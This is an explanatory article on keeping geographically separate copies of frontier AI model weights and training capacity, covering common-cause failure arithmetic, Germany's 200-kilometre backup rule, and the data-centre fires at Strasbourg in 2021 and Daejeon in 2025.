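# Geographic redundancy of frontier AI model weights and training sites

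## What has to survive, and why separate copies can fail together

Geographic redundancy means keeping copies of data, or spare computing capacity, at sites far enough apart that one local event does not hit them all. Data-centre operators use it to protect against fire, flood and war. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, need it for model weights and training sites, which are very different kinds of assets. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They fit on a handful of disks, and whoever holds them can run the model. The campuses where developers train these models cost billions of dollars and can draw as much power as a large city.

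How far apart sites need to be depends on the hazard. Every local event has a hazard footprint, the area it can damage or disable. Most fires affect one building, while a large earthquake can affect a whole province. A backup survives if the separation distance, the distance between a site and its backup, puts it outside that footprint. Some hazards have no geographic footprint. A faulty software update reaches every machine that installs it, and a government order binds every site within that government's reach. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for an event or fault that disables several supposedly independent copies or sites. A correlated hazard is a weaker link between sites, in which the loss of one makes it more likely that another fails at about the same time, as when a heatwave strains two power grids.

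Cloud companies offer different degrees of geographic separation. An availability zone is one or more data centres that the company treats as separate from others in the same region, and a region is a group of zones in one metropolitan or national area. Using two zones should protect a customer against the loss of a building to fire. Using two regions guards against larger disasters, but both regions may still depend on the company's control plane, the software that configures, authorises and directs the machines.

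### What a developer could lose

The weights of released models are usually the safest. If the developer published them for download, people around the world hold copies. If it kept them private and sells access, every site that answers customers' requests holds a working copy, so a company serving several regions already stores its weights in several places. The protection from these working copies ends when the company retires the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not specify how many copies it would keep or where.

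Unreleased weights have no customers and so no incidental copies. Neither do checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run, holding the weights and the optimizer's data, from which training can resume. (The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights; it keeps running averages of its past corrections, and without them a run cannot pick up exactly where it stopped.)

To use those files, a developer also needs the code that defines the model and the code that trains it. To repeat or continue a training run, it needs the training data, which can be much larger than the model. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the storage behind large training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. One text model there had a dataset of about 20 terabytes, while a model that also learned from images and video had about 6 petabytes,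 three hundred times as much. If the developer encrypts its files, it also needs the decryption keys, which are tiny, but losing them can make every copy worthless. Finally, it needs chips and buildings with enough electricity to run them.

Two quantities describe how well a backup arrangement would work after a disaster. The recovery point is how much recent work may be lost in a failure. NIST, the US standards agency, formally defines it in its *RPO* glossary entry as the point in time to which an organisation must be able to recover its data after an outage. The recovery time is how long restoration may take. Ohio State University's disaster-recovery guidance follows NIST in setting this limit at the point where a longer recovery would start to harm the organisation's work.

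ByteDance's figures illustrate the recovery point in practice. The training runs that Chen and colleagues traced saved a checkpoint every 200 or 500 steps, and a step took between 8 and 19 seconds, so they saved once every half-hour to two hours. A fire just before a save would destroy that much work, provided the previous checkpoint was already stored off-site.

Developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from failures of individual machines, and a system that does this well may give no protection against the loss of the site. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, roughly one every three hours, of which 419 were unexpected failures of chips or the machines holding them. TierCheck's design keeps one copy of recent changes in the machine's memory and a second in a neighbouring machine in the same rack, since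 copying within a rack is fast and whole racks seldom fail. Complete checkpoints go more slowly to remote storage, but "remote" in this literature means outside the rack, which can be as close as the next hall.

### Minutes for a file, years for a campus

Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. One trillion is a realistic round number for a frontier model, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training methods, includes tests on an internal model with two trillion.

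A training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the working copy of the weights and 12 more for a high-precision master copy and the optimizer's two running averages. At 14 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has a 14-terabyte checkpoint. Some teams save only the 12 bytes, since software can regenerate the working copy from the master. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports one such checkpoint, which measured 1,863 GiB (2.0 terabytes) for 166.7 billion parameters. ByteDance's checkpoints ranged from 1 to 10 terabytes.

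A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves 14 terabytes in a little under 19 minutes, and the bare weights in under three minutes. The 6-petabyte dataset would take five and a half days.

Real transfers take longer than the ideal 19 minutes, as ByteDance's experience shows. Its engineers regularly test half-trained models at other data centres, and one test had to pull 2.6 terabytes across the long-distance network. Reading that data and writing out the merged result took about two hours; at the same pace, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about eleven. The link could carry 60 gigabits per second, but over 60% of the pieces in the checkpoint were smaller than 16 kilobytes, and each needed several round trips of about a tenth of a second. About two hundred other tasks were also competing for the same capacity. When the engineers began copying checkpoints ahead of time in large blocks, the average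 delay at this stage fell by 76%. A team that has not prepared is more likely to need hours. Even so, a second copy of the files is cheap by the industry's standards.

A second campus, by contrast, can take years and billions of dollars to build. One example is Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta, which OpenAI probably also uses. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), which relies largely on satellite and drone images, estimates that the first two buildings cost $12.2 billion. Contractors began clearing land in April 2023, and those buildings were running thirty months later, in October 2025. Two more followed in June 2026, bringing the total to $24.1 billion and 636 megawatts of computing equipment.

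Other sites have gone up faster. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the shortest figure is based on a company's own projection. The same survey put a typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Because that hardware goes out of date within a few years, a spare campus kept idle for emergencies would lose much of its value without being used. In practice, a developer that wants redundant sites has to use all of them and accept that losing one would reduce its capacity. Renting a replacement may not be possible either. Epoch AI ranks the Atlanta campus fifth among known AI data centres by power, and the four larger ones already have owners and users.

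Separate buildings can also belong to the same site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings less than about 10 km apart as a single data centre, which is about right for a flood or a regional blackout.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being lost each year. If the causes of loss at two sites are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is about once in ten thousand years. With a third site, losing all three in the same year would happen about once in a million years. This multiplication is the reason to use several sites, but it holds only if the failures are independent.

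The nuclear industry recognised early that one cause can disable a reactor's duplicate pumps, valves and sensors together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, divide a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, the property that exposed the others to it as well. The failures need not happen at the same moment. Damp air in a room may ruin several gas detectors weeks apart, and that still counts as a common cause failure if the plant needed them all in the meantime.

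Rausand lists ten typical coupling factors: the same design, hardware, function, software, installation staff, maintenance and operating staff, procedures, interfaces, environment and physical location. Distance between sites removes the shared location and usually most of the shared environment. It doesn't remove the other eight, and most of them apply to a company that builds its campuses to one plan, with one supplier's chips and one operations team.

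The simplest way to put this into numbers is the beta-factor model. It splits the failure rate of each item into an independent part and a shared part, and beta (β) is the shared part as a fraction of the whole. If p is each site's yearly chance of loss, the chance of losing all n sites is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

where the first term is the shared event that takes everything and the second is separate bad luck at every site. With p at 1% and β at one tenth, the shared event has a yearly chance of 0.1%, and each site keeps an independent risk of 0.9%. The chance of losing two sites is then 0.1% plus 0.9% of 0.9%, which comes to about 0.108%. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent sites. A third site brings it down only to about 0.100%.

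| Share of the risk that is common (β) | Yearly chance of losing both of two sites | Yearly chance of losing all of three sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.0198% | 0.0101% |
| 5% | 0.0590% | 0.0501% |
| 10% | 0.1081% | 0.1001% |

Adding sites cannot push the probability of losing every site below βp. When 10% of each site's risk is shared, adding a third site to two existing ones cuts that probability by less than 10%, while removing the shared cause would cut it by more than 90%. When 5% is shared, removing the cause is still much more effective. When 1% is shared, either step cuts the probability roughly in half.

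The tenth in this example is an illustration, not a measurement of any AI company's sites, but it is comparable to some values used in engineering practice. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 contains a checklist of about forty questions for estimating beta. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and the valves or switches they control, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units in between. Physical separation is one of its eight topics. Data centres under common management, running common software, could plausibly have a beta above both ranges.

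The model is crude in two ways that matter for geography. It assumes that a shared event takes out every site or none, so it cannot represent a regional blackout that stops two neighbouring campuses but spares a third on another continent. It therefore undervalues a distant third site against the hazards that distance protects against. The model also holds each site's total risk fixed, so lowering β from 10% to 1% raises the independent risk from 0.9% to 0.99%, whereas a company that moves its backup off a shared flood plain reduces its total risk. Rausand makes this second criticism and notes that users of the model often forget to correct for it.

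Redundancy fails if the second loss comes before the operator has replaced the first, even if the two losses fall in different calendar years. Assume the same 1% yearly risk and no shared causes. If staff can copy a lost file again within a day, the chance of losing the surviving copy in that time is about 1 in 36,500. If a campus takes thirty months to rebuild, the chance of losing its partner in that time is about 1 in 40.

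### Damage nobody notices

That calculation assumes that somebody knows about the first loss. Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006), in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, built a model of replicated storage around the cases where nobody does. They separate visible faults, such as a dead disk, from latent faults, which lie undiscovered until someone reads the data: a decayed sector, an accidental overwrite, a file in a format no current program can open. Two copies fail when a second fault arrives before anyone has repaired the first, and for a latent fault that window includes all the time it went unseen. Where latent faults are the commoner kind, the average time until data loss is roughly

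α × (mean time to a latent fault)² ÷ (mean time to detect it + mean time to repair it)

The factor α is 1 if the copies are independent and smaller if one fault makes the next come sooner.

In a published example, a pair of mirrored disks has a latent fault every 280,000 hours on average, and repair takes 20 minutes. If nobody ever checks the disks, the chance of losing data within 50 years is 79%. Checking three times a year cuts it to 0.8%, but correlated faults, with α at 0.1, raise it to 7.8%. The disks are twenty years old, so the absolute figures should not be applied to a modern data centre. The lasting finding is that checking reduces the risk a hundredfold and takes only some reading time.

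Baker and colleagues admit that 0.1 is close to a guess. They estimate that α could lie anywhere across at least five orders of magnitude, and they call modelling correlation something of a black art. Their formula also predicts more benefit from extra copies than the beta-factor model does. It assumes that correlated faults arrive one after another, leaving some time for repair, so each further copy still multiplies the expected lifetime, though by less than if faults were independent. The beta-factor model assumes that correlated faults arrive together. Which model is more accurate depends on the hazard. An alert operator has a chance to act when disks from one manufacturing batch start failing, but not when every site executes the same deletion command.

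Their examples of correlation are more persuasive than the parameter. In a disk farm at Berkeley, a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts over six months. When a New York data centre was destroyed on 11 September 2001, a backup across a river took over correctly, but it eventually stopped because it could not run unattended and staff could not get through the chaos in the streets. Losing an encryption key shared by every copy makes all of them useless. An administrator who can reach every copy can damage all of them with one mistake, so the British Library arranged its digital archive so that no administrator could affect more than one replica.

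A copy can also be intact but unusable when it is needed. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research lab and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another lab. Few people knew about the tapes, and by the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, would have shown that every tape was intact. But it confirms only that the bits have not changed, not that anyone still has the key, the code and the knowledge to use them. The only full test is to restore the copy somewhere else and run it.

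Training teams routinely perform half of that test. Chen and colleagues describe one job at ByteDance that restarted four times in 111 minutes, loading a checkpoint at each start. Such restarts reduce goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps, but they show that the nearby checkpoint works. Teams don't test the distant copy this way unless someone schedules it, and they test the weights of a retired model even less. A backup site may also have a different number or arrangement of chips. Olmo-core checkpoints don't depend on how the original run divided the model among its machines, so a different cluster can load them. A team whose format lacks this property should find that out before it loses its main site.

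Libraries have taken constant checking furthest. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a system called Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, an early version of which about fifty libraries had been testing since 1999. Each library keeps its own copy of the electronic journals it subscribes to, on a cheap computer it controls. Every few months, that computer asks a sample of the others to compute a fresh hash (a checksum that is very hard to forge) of the same material and send it back as a vote. If the votes overwhelmingly match its own copy, it does nothing. If they overwhelmingly disagree, it fetches a repair from one of the others and counts again. If the result is in between, it alerts a human. The protocol is deliberately slow to hinder attackers, who usually need rapid change, which an archive never does. In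 simulations, an adversary who suddenly took control of a third of the machines and kept attacking for years raised the chance of a reader meeting a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

An AI developer could use part of this approach by comparing hashes of the weights between sites, which reveals nothing useful about the weights and moves almost no data. With only two copies, a mismatch does not show which one is wrong, so the developer would also want a third copy or a trusted record of the original hash.

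The rest of the design depends on the material being public. LOCKSS keeps its copies independent by spreading them among institutions with different managers. It also avoids long-term secrets such as encryption keys, because Maniatis and colleagues expected secrets to leak over the decades and saw no good way to recover when they did. A company guarding unreleased weights can't spread them among independent institutions or do without long-term secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, values frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars of investment and warns that a thief could easily use them. Adding copies, holders and spare keys makes the weights less likely to be lost but easier to steal.

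## Germany's 200-kilometre rule for backup data centres

Since December 2018, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has recommended that data centres backing each other up against large disasters be at least about 200 km apart, and never less than 100 km. Before then, the usual German figure was 5 km. According to Bütow (2019), in *Thus Spoke the BSI…*, an article for the IT company T-Systems, the financial regulator BaFin expected the two data centres behind a bank's services to be at least 5 km apart.

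The 5 km figure is based on the size of evacuation zones. The second version of the criteria, BSI's *Kriterien für die Standortwahl von Rechenzentren* (2019), lists events that can close off a neighbourhood, such as a large fire, an accident with dangerous goods or an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The authorities may evacuate everything within 1,500 m. A circle of that radius can contain two sites up to 3 km apart, so BSI triples the radius to leave a margin and rounds up to 5 km. It would prefer 10 to 15 km, so that traffic jams around a cordon don't affect both sites.

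BSI kept the 5 km figure for what it calls operational redundancy, where a nearby site takes over when its partner fails. The 200 km figure is for georedundancy, which should survive an event that hits a whole part of the country. Open Telekom Cloud's *What is georedundancy?* instead describes the change as an increase from 5 to 200 km. Operators whose working sites have to be close together can still keep a backup of the data at a distant third site. Some operators don't need a distant site, and BSI gives the example of an amusement park with two data centres controlling its rides, which would no longer be needed if a storm destroyed the park. Model weights are different because they keep their full value even if the building that holds them is destroyed.

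### Where the 200 km came from

BSI cites the 2013 floods on the Elbe and Danube and the 2005 snowstorm in the Münsterland, in north-western Germany, which cut off electricity there for days. Both disasters covered a far larger area than an evacuation does, but neither yields a figure of 200 km by itself. BSI bases the number on the extent of past disasters, the falling chance that one event reaches both sites as they move apart, and the limited size of Germany, which caps the distance an operator can achieve in practice. The last reason is unrelated to hazards, and an agency in a smaller country that reasoned the same way would have to set a shorter distance.

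A 200-kilometre minimum rules out many pairs of cities even within Germany. Cologne, Essen, Stuttgart and Nuremberg are all less than 200 km from Frankfurt, according to *Geo-redundant data center should be at least 200 km away* by the hosting company centron.

BSI acknowledges in its appendix that no compelling physical reason supports the 200 km figure or any other distance in the document, and that the distances can only be reasonable and plausible. The other recommendations it found ranged from "several kilometres" to at least 5,000 km, and hardly any included a derivation.

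Much of the document deals directly with shared causes of failure. No two sites in a group should stand in the same river system, unless the additional ones are at least 5 m above the highest flood since 1960. Only one may stand in the windiest coastal zone, and only one may draw on any given segment of the national transmission grid. A segment is the smallest part that the grid operator has to switch off when something breaks. In a group of three or more, two sites may share a segment if both have generators able to carry the full load for 120 hours. A caterer that serves several sites may not cook for their staff in the same kitchen. That rule goes back to a 2012 norovirus outbreak, in which contaminated frozen strawberries made more than 10,000 people ill in five German states. Rausand calls shared conditions like these coupling factors.

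BSI's document leaves attacks with military weapons to a separate security assessment, so its 200 km rule was not meant to address events like the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026.

### Whom the recommendation binds

The 200-kilometre rule is not formally binding. BSI's *Criteria for selecting the location of data centres (DC)* (2019), the agency's English summary, calls the document "a manual and guideline for decision-making", and the full text states that it does not aim to make any particular kind of redundancy compulsory. It is mainly for data centres that are allowed less than an hour of downtime a year. An operator that falls short of the stated distances should have a compelling technical or operational reason, take other measures to make up for the added risk, and document the decision. Lower running costs do not count as a compelling reason. For a georedundant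 pair well under 200 km apart, the operator should produce a detailed written justification and a risk analysis.

The pressure to comply is indirect. Bütow and centron both noted in 2019 that BaFin usually follows BSI's recommendations, which would extend this one to banks and insurers. Open Telekom Cloud points to German law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and health companies, to secure their IT to the "state of the art". All three companies sell space or services in distant data centres, so they had an interest in making the recommendation sound important. Bütow admitted that nobody yet knew how binding it would be.

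*Aktualisierte RZ-Standortkriterien vom BSI* (Rüßmann, 2025) reports that version 2.1, published in December 2024, kept both figures. The new version tightened the rules for pairs of data centres that are close together, which should no longer draw power from the same local substation. AI developers outside Germany can use the recommendation only as a benchmark.

### The standards committee's objection

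The first version upset the German data-centre industry. In March 2019 DKE, the national body for electrical and electronic standards, published a protest by its data-centre committee, GK 719 (DKE, 2019). The committee works on EN 50600, the European standard for data centres. Its members came from industry, engineering and insurance associations, and its public-sector seat was vacant.

Under EN 50600, an operator identifies the hazards around a site and reduces each one to an acceptable level by structural, technical or organisational means. This analysis may lead to a georedundant group of sites. The committee objected to fixed distances mainly because risk usually declines gradually with distance, while a threshold implies that it is high on one side and negligible on the other. A proper analysis would show whether two sites share any risks, however far apart they are. DKE also asked how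 BSI had derived 200 km from sources that ranged from 3.5 km to more than 5,000 km. It objected to the grid rule, because data-centre operators do not control the transmission grid, and to a single 120-hour figure for all operators' generators.

BSI had already given its main reason in the first version, in a passage the committee quoted, which said that nobody can predict harmful events accurately enough from past ones. The second version, published seven months after the protest, repeated this and added the three reasons for the 200-kilometre figure. It also dropped the word "exclusively" from the clause on exceptions and allowed operators to deviate where a data centre's purpose requires it. BSI's example, which resembles an archive of model weights, is a site that must keep data safe but doesn't need to provide quick access. Such a site faces different hazards from one that must respond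 in real time, and so needs different measures.

Later events partly supported both sides. In July 2021 the river Ahr, in western Germany, rose 3.3 m above its previous highest level since 1960, according to Rüßmann. BSI had asked for data centres to stand 2 m above that earlier level, so a site that just met the requirement would have been under more than a metre of water. This supported BSI's view that the past is a poor guide. But the remedy in version 2.1 for such valleys was an individual risk analysis that takes historical floods into account, which is the committee's method.

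A risk analysis covers only the hazards the analysts think of. Distance also protects against local hazards they missed. A fixed distance is also harder to argue away, which matters when the company doing the analysis saves money by finding a nearby site acceptable. The committee's approach is stronger against causes that have no location, such as faulty software. An operator can use both methods. The main argument against a fixed distance is its cost, which is low for files as small as model weights.

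### American guidance and the cloud companies

US regulators considered specifying a distance between primary and backup sites but dropped the idea. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies drafted guidance for the firms that complete large payments and securities trades between financial institutions. The agencies asked whether to specify a distance, suggesting 200 to 300 miles (320 to 480 km), and most firms said no, BankTech reported. Joe Anastasio, a partner at the consultancy Capco, told the magazine that the industry had "pushed back so hard" on the idea.

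The final guidance, summarised in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* (2003), recommends placing backups as far away as necessary to escape the primary site's risks, without specifying a distance in miles. Backups should not rely on the same infrastructure components as the primary site. The organisations at the centre of the payment system, which aim to resume work within two hours of a disaster, need a backup a significant distance away, even if that means building a third site. Firms that handle at least 5% of a critical market have a four-hour target and may keep their backup within the range of synchronous storage, which writes every change to both sites at once. If they do, they must address the risk that one disruption hits both sites or their shared workforce, and they should work towards a more distant backup. The result resembles the German scheme, with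 two nearby sites for speed and a remote one for large disasters.

NIST lets operators decide how far apart their sites should be. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes a control on alternate storage sites, whose text appears in ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control*. Organisations should separate the two sites enough to reduce their exposure to the same threats, and use their own risk assessments to decide how much is enough. The threats include natural disasters, structural failures, hostile attacks and human error. The guidance calls the degree of separation "less relevant" for hostile attacks. A storm affects a limited area, but an attacker can choose two targets far apart, and an intruder on the company's network may reach both sites without travelling. Moving a copy of the weights from 5 km away to 500 km does little to stop such an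 intruder from stealing them.

Cloud companies offer both nearby and distant backup sites. Amazon says the availability zones in a region are many kilometres apart but all within 100 km (60 miles) of one another. These zones provide operational redundancy by the German measure, so a customer that wants 200 km of separation has to use a second region. Microsoft, which has paired many of its regions for backup, has said it prefers at least 300 miles (480 km) between the two where geography allows. Open Telekom Cloud says its German and Dutch sites are more than 500 km apart.

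### What 200 km costs

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through optical fibre, so a signal and its reply take about 2 milliseconds in total over a 200 km cable. No equipment can shorten that delay, and real cables are longer than the straight-line distance between sites. Rüßmann reports a warning in version 2.1 that synchronous storage can have problems above 100 km, mainly because a backup connection must follow a separate route that shares no cable or junction with the first. If the second route is 300 km long, the round trip takes about 3 milliseconds.

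That matters to a database that waits for the distant site to confirm each write before it moves on. If every write depends on the one before, as when thousands of payments change the balance of one account, the round trip sets a ceiling on speed:

| Length of fibre | Delay per round trip | Most dependent writes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.05 ms | 20,000 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 1,000 |
| 200 km | 2 ms | 500 |
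| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 100 |

The table excludes disk and network equipment delays, which lower the figures further, especially at short range. But databases can overlap independent writes, so their total throughput falls by less than the table suggests. Even so, moving from 5 to 200 km can force a bank to redesign its systems. Gerald Miersch, of the German data-centre company PFALZKOM, said in eco's *More Redundancy* (2024) that latency often limits the distance between sites that operate simultaneously, and that the right balance depends on the case.

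The alternative is asynchronous copying, in which the first site continues working without waiting for the second to receive the data. If a disaster destroys the first site, any data not yet copied is lost, and missing payment records may be impossible to reconstruct. In ESJ's *Disaster Recovery Best Practices* (2003), a representative of the storage company EMC explained that financial firms resisted this method because losing even a little information could leave them unable to close out a trade or report properly to the Federal Reserve.

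Training runs tolerate such losses much better, since the developer can repeat the lost steps from the last checkpoint. Suppose a team saves every 30 minutes, and each 14-terabyte checkpoint takes 19 minutes to reach the distant site over a 100-gigabit link. The team loses the most work, 49 minutes of computing, if a fire strikes just before a transfer finishes, because the newest complete copy at the distant site is then from the previous save. Moving the backup from 5 km to 200 km away adds about two thousandths of a second to the wait for confirmation that the data has arrived. Finished weights do not change, so their distant copy is never out of date.

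Distance does slow down software that fetches a checkpoint in small pieces, one after another, instead of in large blocks. If there are 100,000 pieces and each needs three round trips, the round trips alone take ten minutes at 2 milliseconds each, and more than eight hours at the 100 milliseconds that ByteDance's engineers faced.

Staff, unlike data, have to travel between sites. An undated tender on the procurement platform Deutsche eVergabe, for a customer with its main data centre in Mannheim, required a backup site at least 5 km from the main one but no more than 25 minutes away. One crew can cover both sites if it can reach them within half an hour, but a backup 200 km away probably needs a second crew. For unreleased weights, that means more people with physical access to a copy.

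### Hazards wider than 200 km

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. The blackout hit both Lisbon and Barcelona, which are about 1,000 km apart, five times the German distance. Toulouse, about 250 km from Barcelona on the other side of the Pyrenees, kept its electricity. The important boundary was the weak link between the Iberian grid and the rest of Europe's, which an operator could have identified only by studying the grid. BSI's rule about separate segments would not have helped a pair of sites inside Spain either, because the whole peninsula's transmission network failed. Generators would have helped them. Most customers had power again by the next morning, well within the 120 hours that BSI requires sites to endure, but that requirement applies only to sites that share a segment.

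Geomagnetic storms can affect even larger areas. They begin when a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. This drives currents through long conductors, especially power lines, which can trip protective equipment or overheat transformers. In March 1989 such a storm brought down Quebec's grid in about a minute and a half and left some six million people without electricity for about nine hours. It also damaged a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. A severe storm can disturb grids in North America and northern Europe at the same time, so two sites on different continents may both be exposed. Latitude, the rock under the power lines and the design of the grid affect the risk more than the distance between the sites does.

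Neither kind of event would erase the weights, because the currents build up over many kilometres of wire and a disk keeps its contents without power. The computing would stop, however, and generators are a realistic remedy only for small loads. Running the 636 megawatts of computing equipment at Microsoft's Atlanta campus for 120 hours would take about 19 million litres of diesel, at roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre. A one-kilowatt storage server, enough to keep a copy of the weights accessible, would need 30 litres for the same period.

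## Fires that destroyed data kept at one site: Strasbourg 2021 and Daejeon 2025

Unlike a blackout, a fire destroys the disks, but a backup even a few kilometres away should survive. Customers of a French hosting company in 2021 and the South Korean civil service in 2025 lost data to fires because they had no copy at another site.

### Strasbourg, March 2021

OVH (now OVHcloud) operated four adjacent data-centre buildings in the port of Strasbourg and was finishing a fifth. An alarm went off at 00:35 on 10 March 2021. According to the *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's industrial-accident investigation bureau, the fire broke out almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of the building called SBG2. One room held lead-acid batteries, and the other held the inverter they were connected to, which supplied the servers with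 alternating current. Technicians had worked on that inverter in the preceding days because it kept switching into bypass mode for no known reason. The investigators could not establish the cause of the fire, partly because court-appointed experts were examining the equipment separately.

OVH designed SBG2 to cool its servers with outside air. The building had six levels, treated wood floors and openings in the façade. Smoke reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. The local fire service found that two interior courtyards had acted as chimneys, according to a summary on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers. The site had no automatic extinguishing system, and the only nearby hydrant delivered too little water. By 02:00 the whole building was burning. A fireboat on the Rhine arrived an hour later and kept the fire from spreading much further.

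The site's backup power made the fire harder to fight. Firefighters arrived at 00:59, saw electric arcs, and could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off. Cutting the power took time because the site had two mains connections, diesel generators that started automatically, rooms full of charged batteries, and no easily accessible master switch. OVH's staff had to disable the generators by hand. The grid operator cut the mains from an upstream substation at 01:50, and the batteries lasted roughly another 20 minutes. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe only from about 02:30, almost two hours after the alarm.

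The fire destroyed SBG2. SBG1, built from stacked containers, lost 4 of its 12 rooms. SBG3 was about as close to SBG2 but stood behind walls designed to hold back fire for two hours, and it was damaged much less, even though some fire doors had stayed open during the evacuation. Servers the fire didn't reach also went offline, because power was cut to the whole site and OVH then kept everything off for safety checks. At worst, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable.

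Some customers lost their backups along with the originals because OVH had stored both in the same building, although it had another large site at Roubaix, roughly 400 km away. One of these customers, the French company France Bati Courtage, had paid OVH for automatic backups under a contract that described the backup storage as physically isolated from the customer's server. In January 2023 the commercial court in Lille, ruling at first instance, held that keeping the backups in SBG2 with the server broke the contract, and awarded damages. "Physically isolated" can mean a different disk, machine or room, so a contract that names the city where the backup is kept is much less ambiguous.

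BEA-RI recommended fire-resistant walls and floors between server rooms, especially between rooms that back each other up. This is sensible advice for keeping a service running, and SBG3 shows that such walls help, but they only delay a fire. A backup in the next room still depends on the fire service arriving and being able to use its water. BEA-RI also noted that OVH held a security approval from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which allowed it to host data for public bodies and operators of vital services. It wanted future approvals to take fire safety into account. An AI developer could also overlook fire if it chose where to store its weights solely by how hard the site is to break into.

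### Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs government computing at three centres, in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* puts the total at some 1,600 systems, about 40% of them in Daejeon. The Daejeon fire began during work to move lithium batteries from the computer rooms to the basement. NIRS was having them moved because it had recognised that they were a fire risk, Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports.

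On 26 September 2025, a battery sparked and caught fire during that work. In its plan for reorganising government computing, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee says the fire started in a fifth-floor server room, which burned out completely. Talib (2025) places it in the basement in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, written for the data-centre research company Uptime Institute a few weeks after the fire. The committee's account is later and official, so it is probably right. Some of the batteries were 11 years old, and they had stood within 60 cm of running servers. The fire burned for 22 hours and destroyed 384 battery packs, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*.

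A year later, state auditors blamed both the contractors and NIRS. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the original contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms, which worked without safety measures. The data centre had also refused a request for a fire safety inspection.

The fire destroyed 96 systems but stopped 709, every government system in the building. (Early reports said 647.) So for each system it destroyed, it took more than six others offline. Recovery was slow:

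| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | About 15% of systems working again, and about half of the most important ones |
| 14 November 2025 | 693 systems restored in Daejeon |
| 30 December 2025 | The remaining 16 restored in Daegu, 95 days after the fire |

The figures for 1 October come from Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*, and the later ones from the National AI Strategy Committee.

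An interior ministry source quoted by BEST Magazine said that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backup data, online or offline. But none of the 96 had a disaster-recovery system, meaning standby machines ready to take over, and only 4.3% of the centre's servers did, according to figures from a governing-party lawmaker's office cited in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

Those 95 systems may have had a recent recovery point, but their recovery time was very long. The government already owned buildings well outside the fire's reach in Gwangju and Daegu, both more than 100 km from Daejeon, but it had not put enough spare machines in them.

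The 96th system was the G-Drive, an online drive where civil servants each kept up to 30 GB of work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building. Reports of how many people lost files range from 125,000, in Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*, to about 750,000, in MLex's *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*. Six days after the fire, the government acknowledged that the drive would be hard to recover because nobody had backed it up, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The ministry source said the drive "couldn't have a backup system due to its large capacity".

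It is hard to accept that the drive was technically too large to back up. The obstacle was more likely the budget. Twenty-nine 30-terabyte disks, a size already on sale in 2025, would hold its 858 terabytes. A backup system also needs spare disks, servers and staff, but would still be modest for a national government. A 100-gigabit link could send the whole drive to Daegu in 19 hours, and a link a tenth as fast could do it in eight days. After that, only new and changed files would need copying.

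### How often data centres burn

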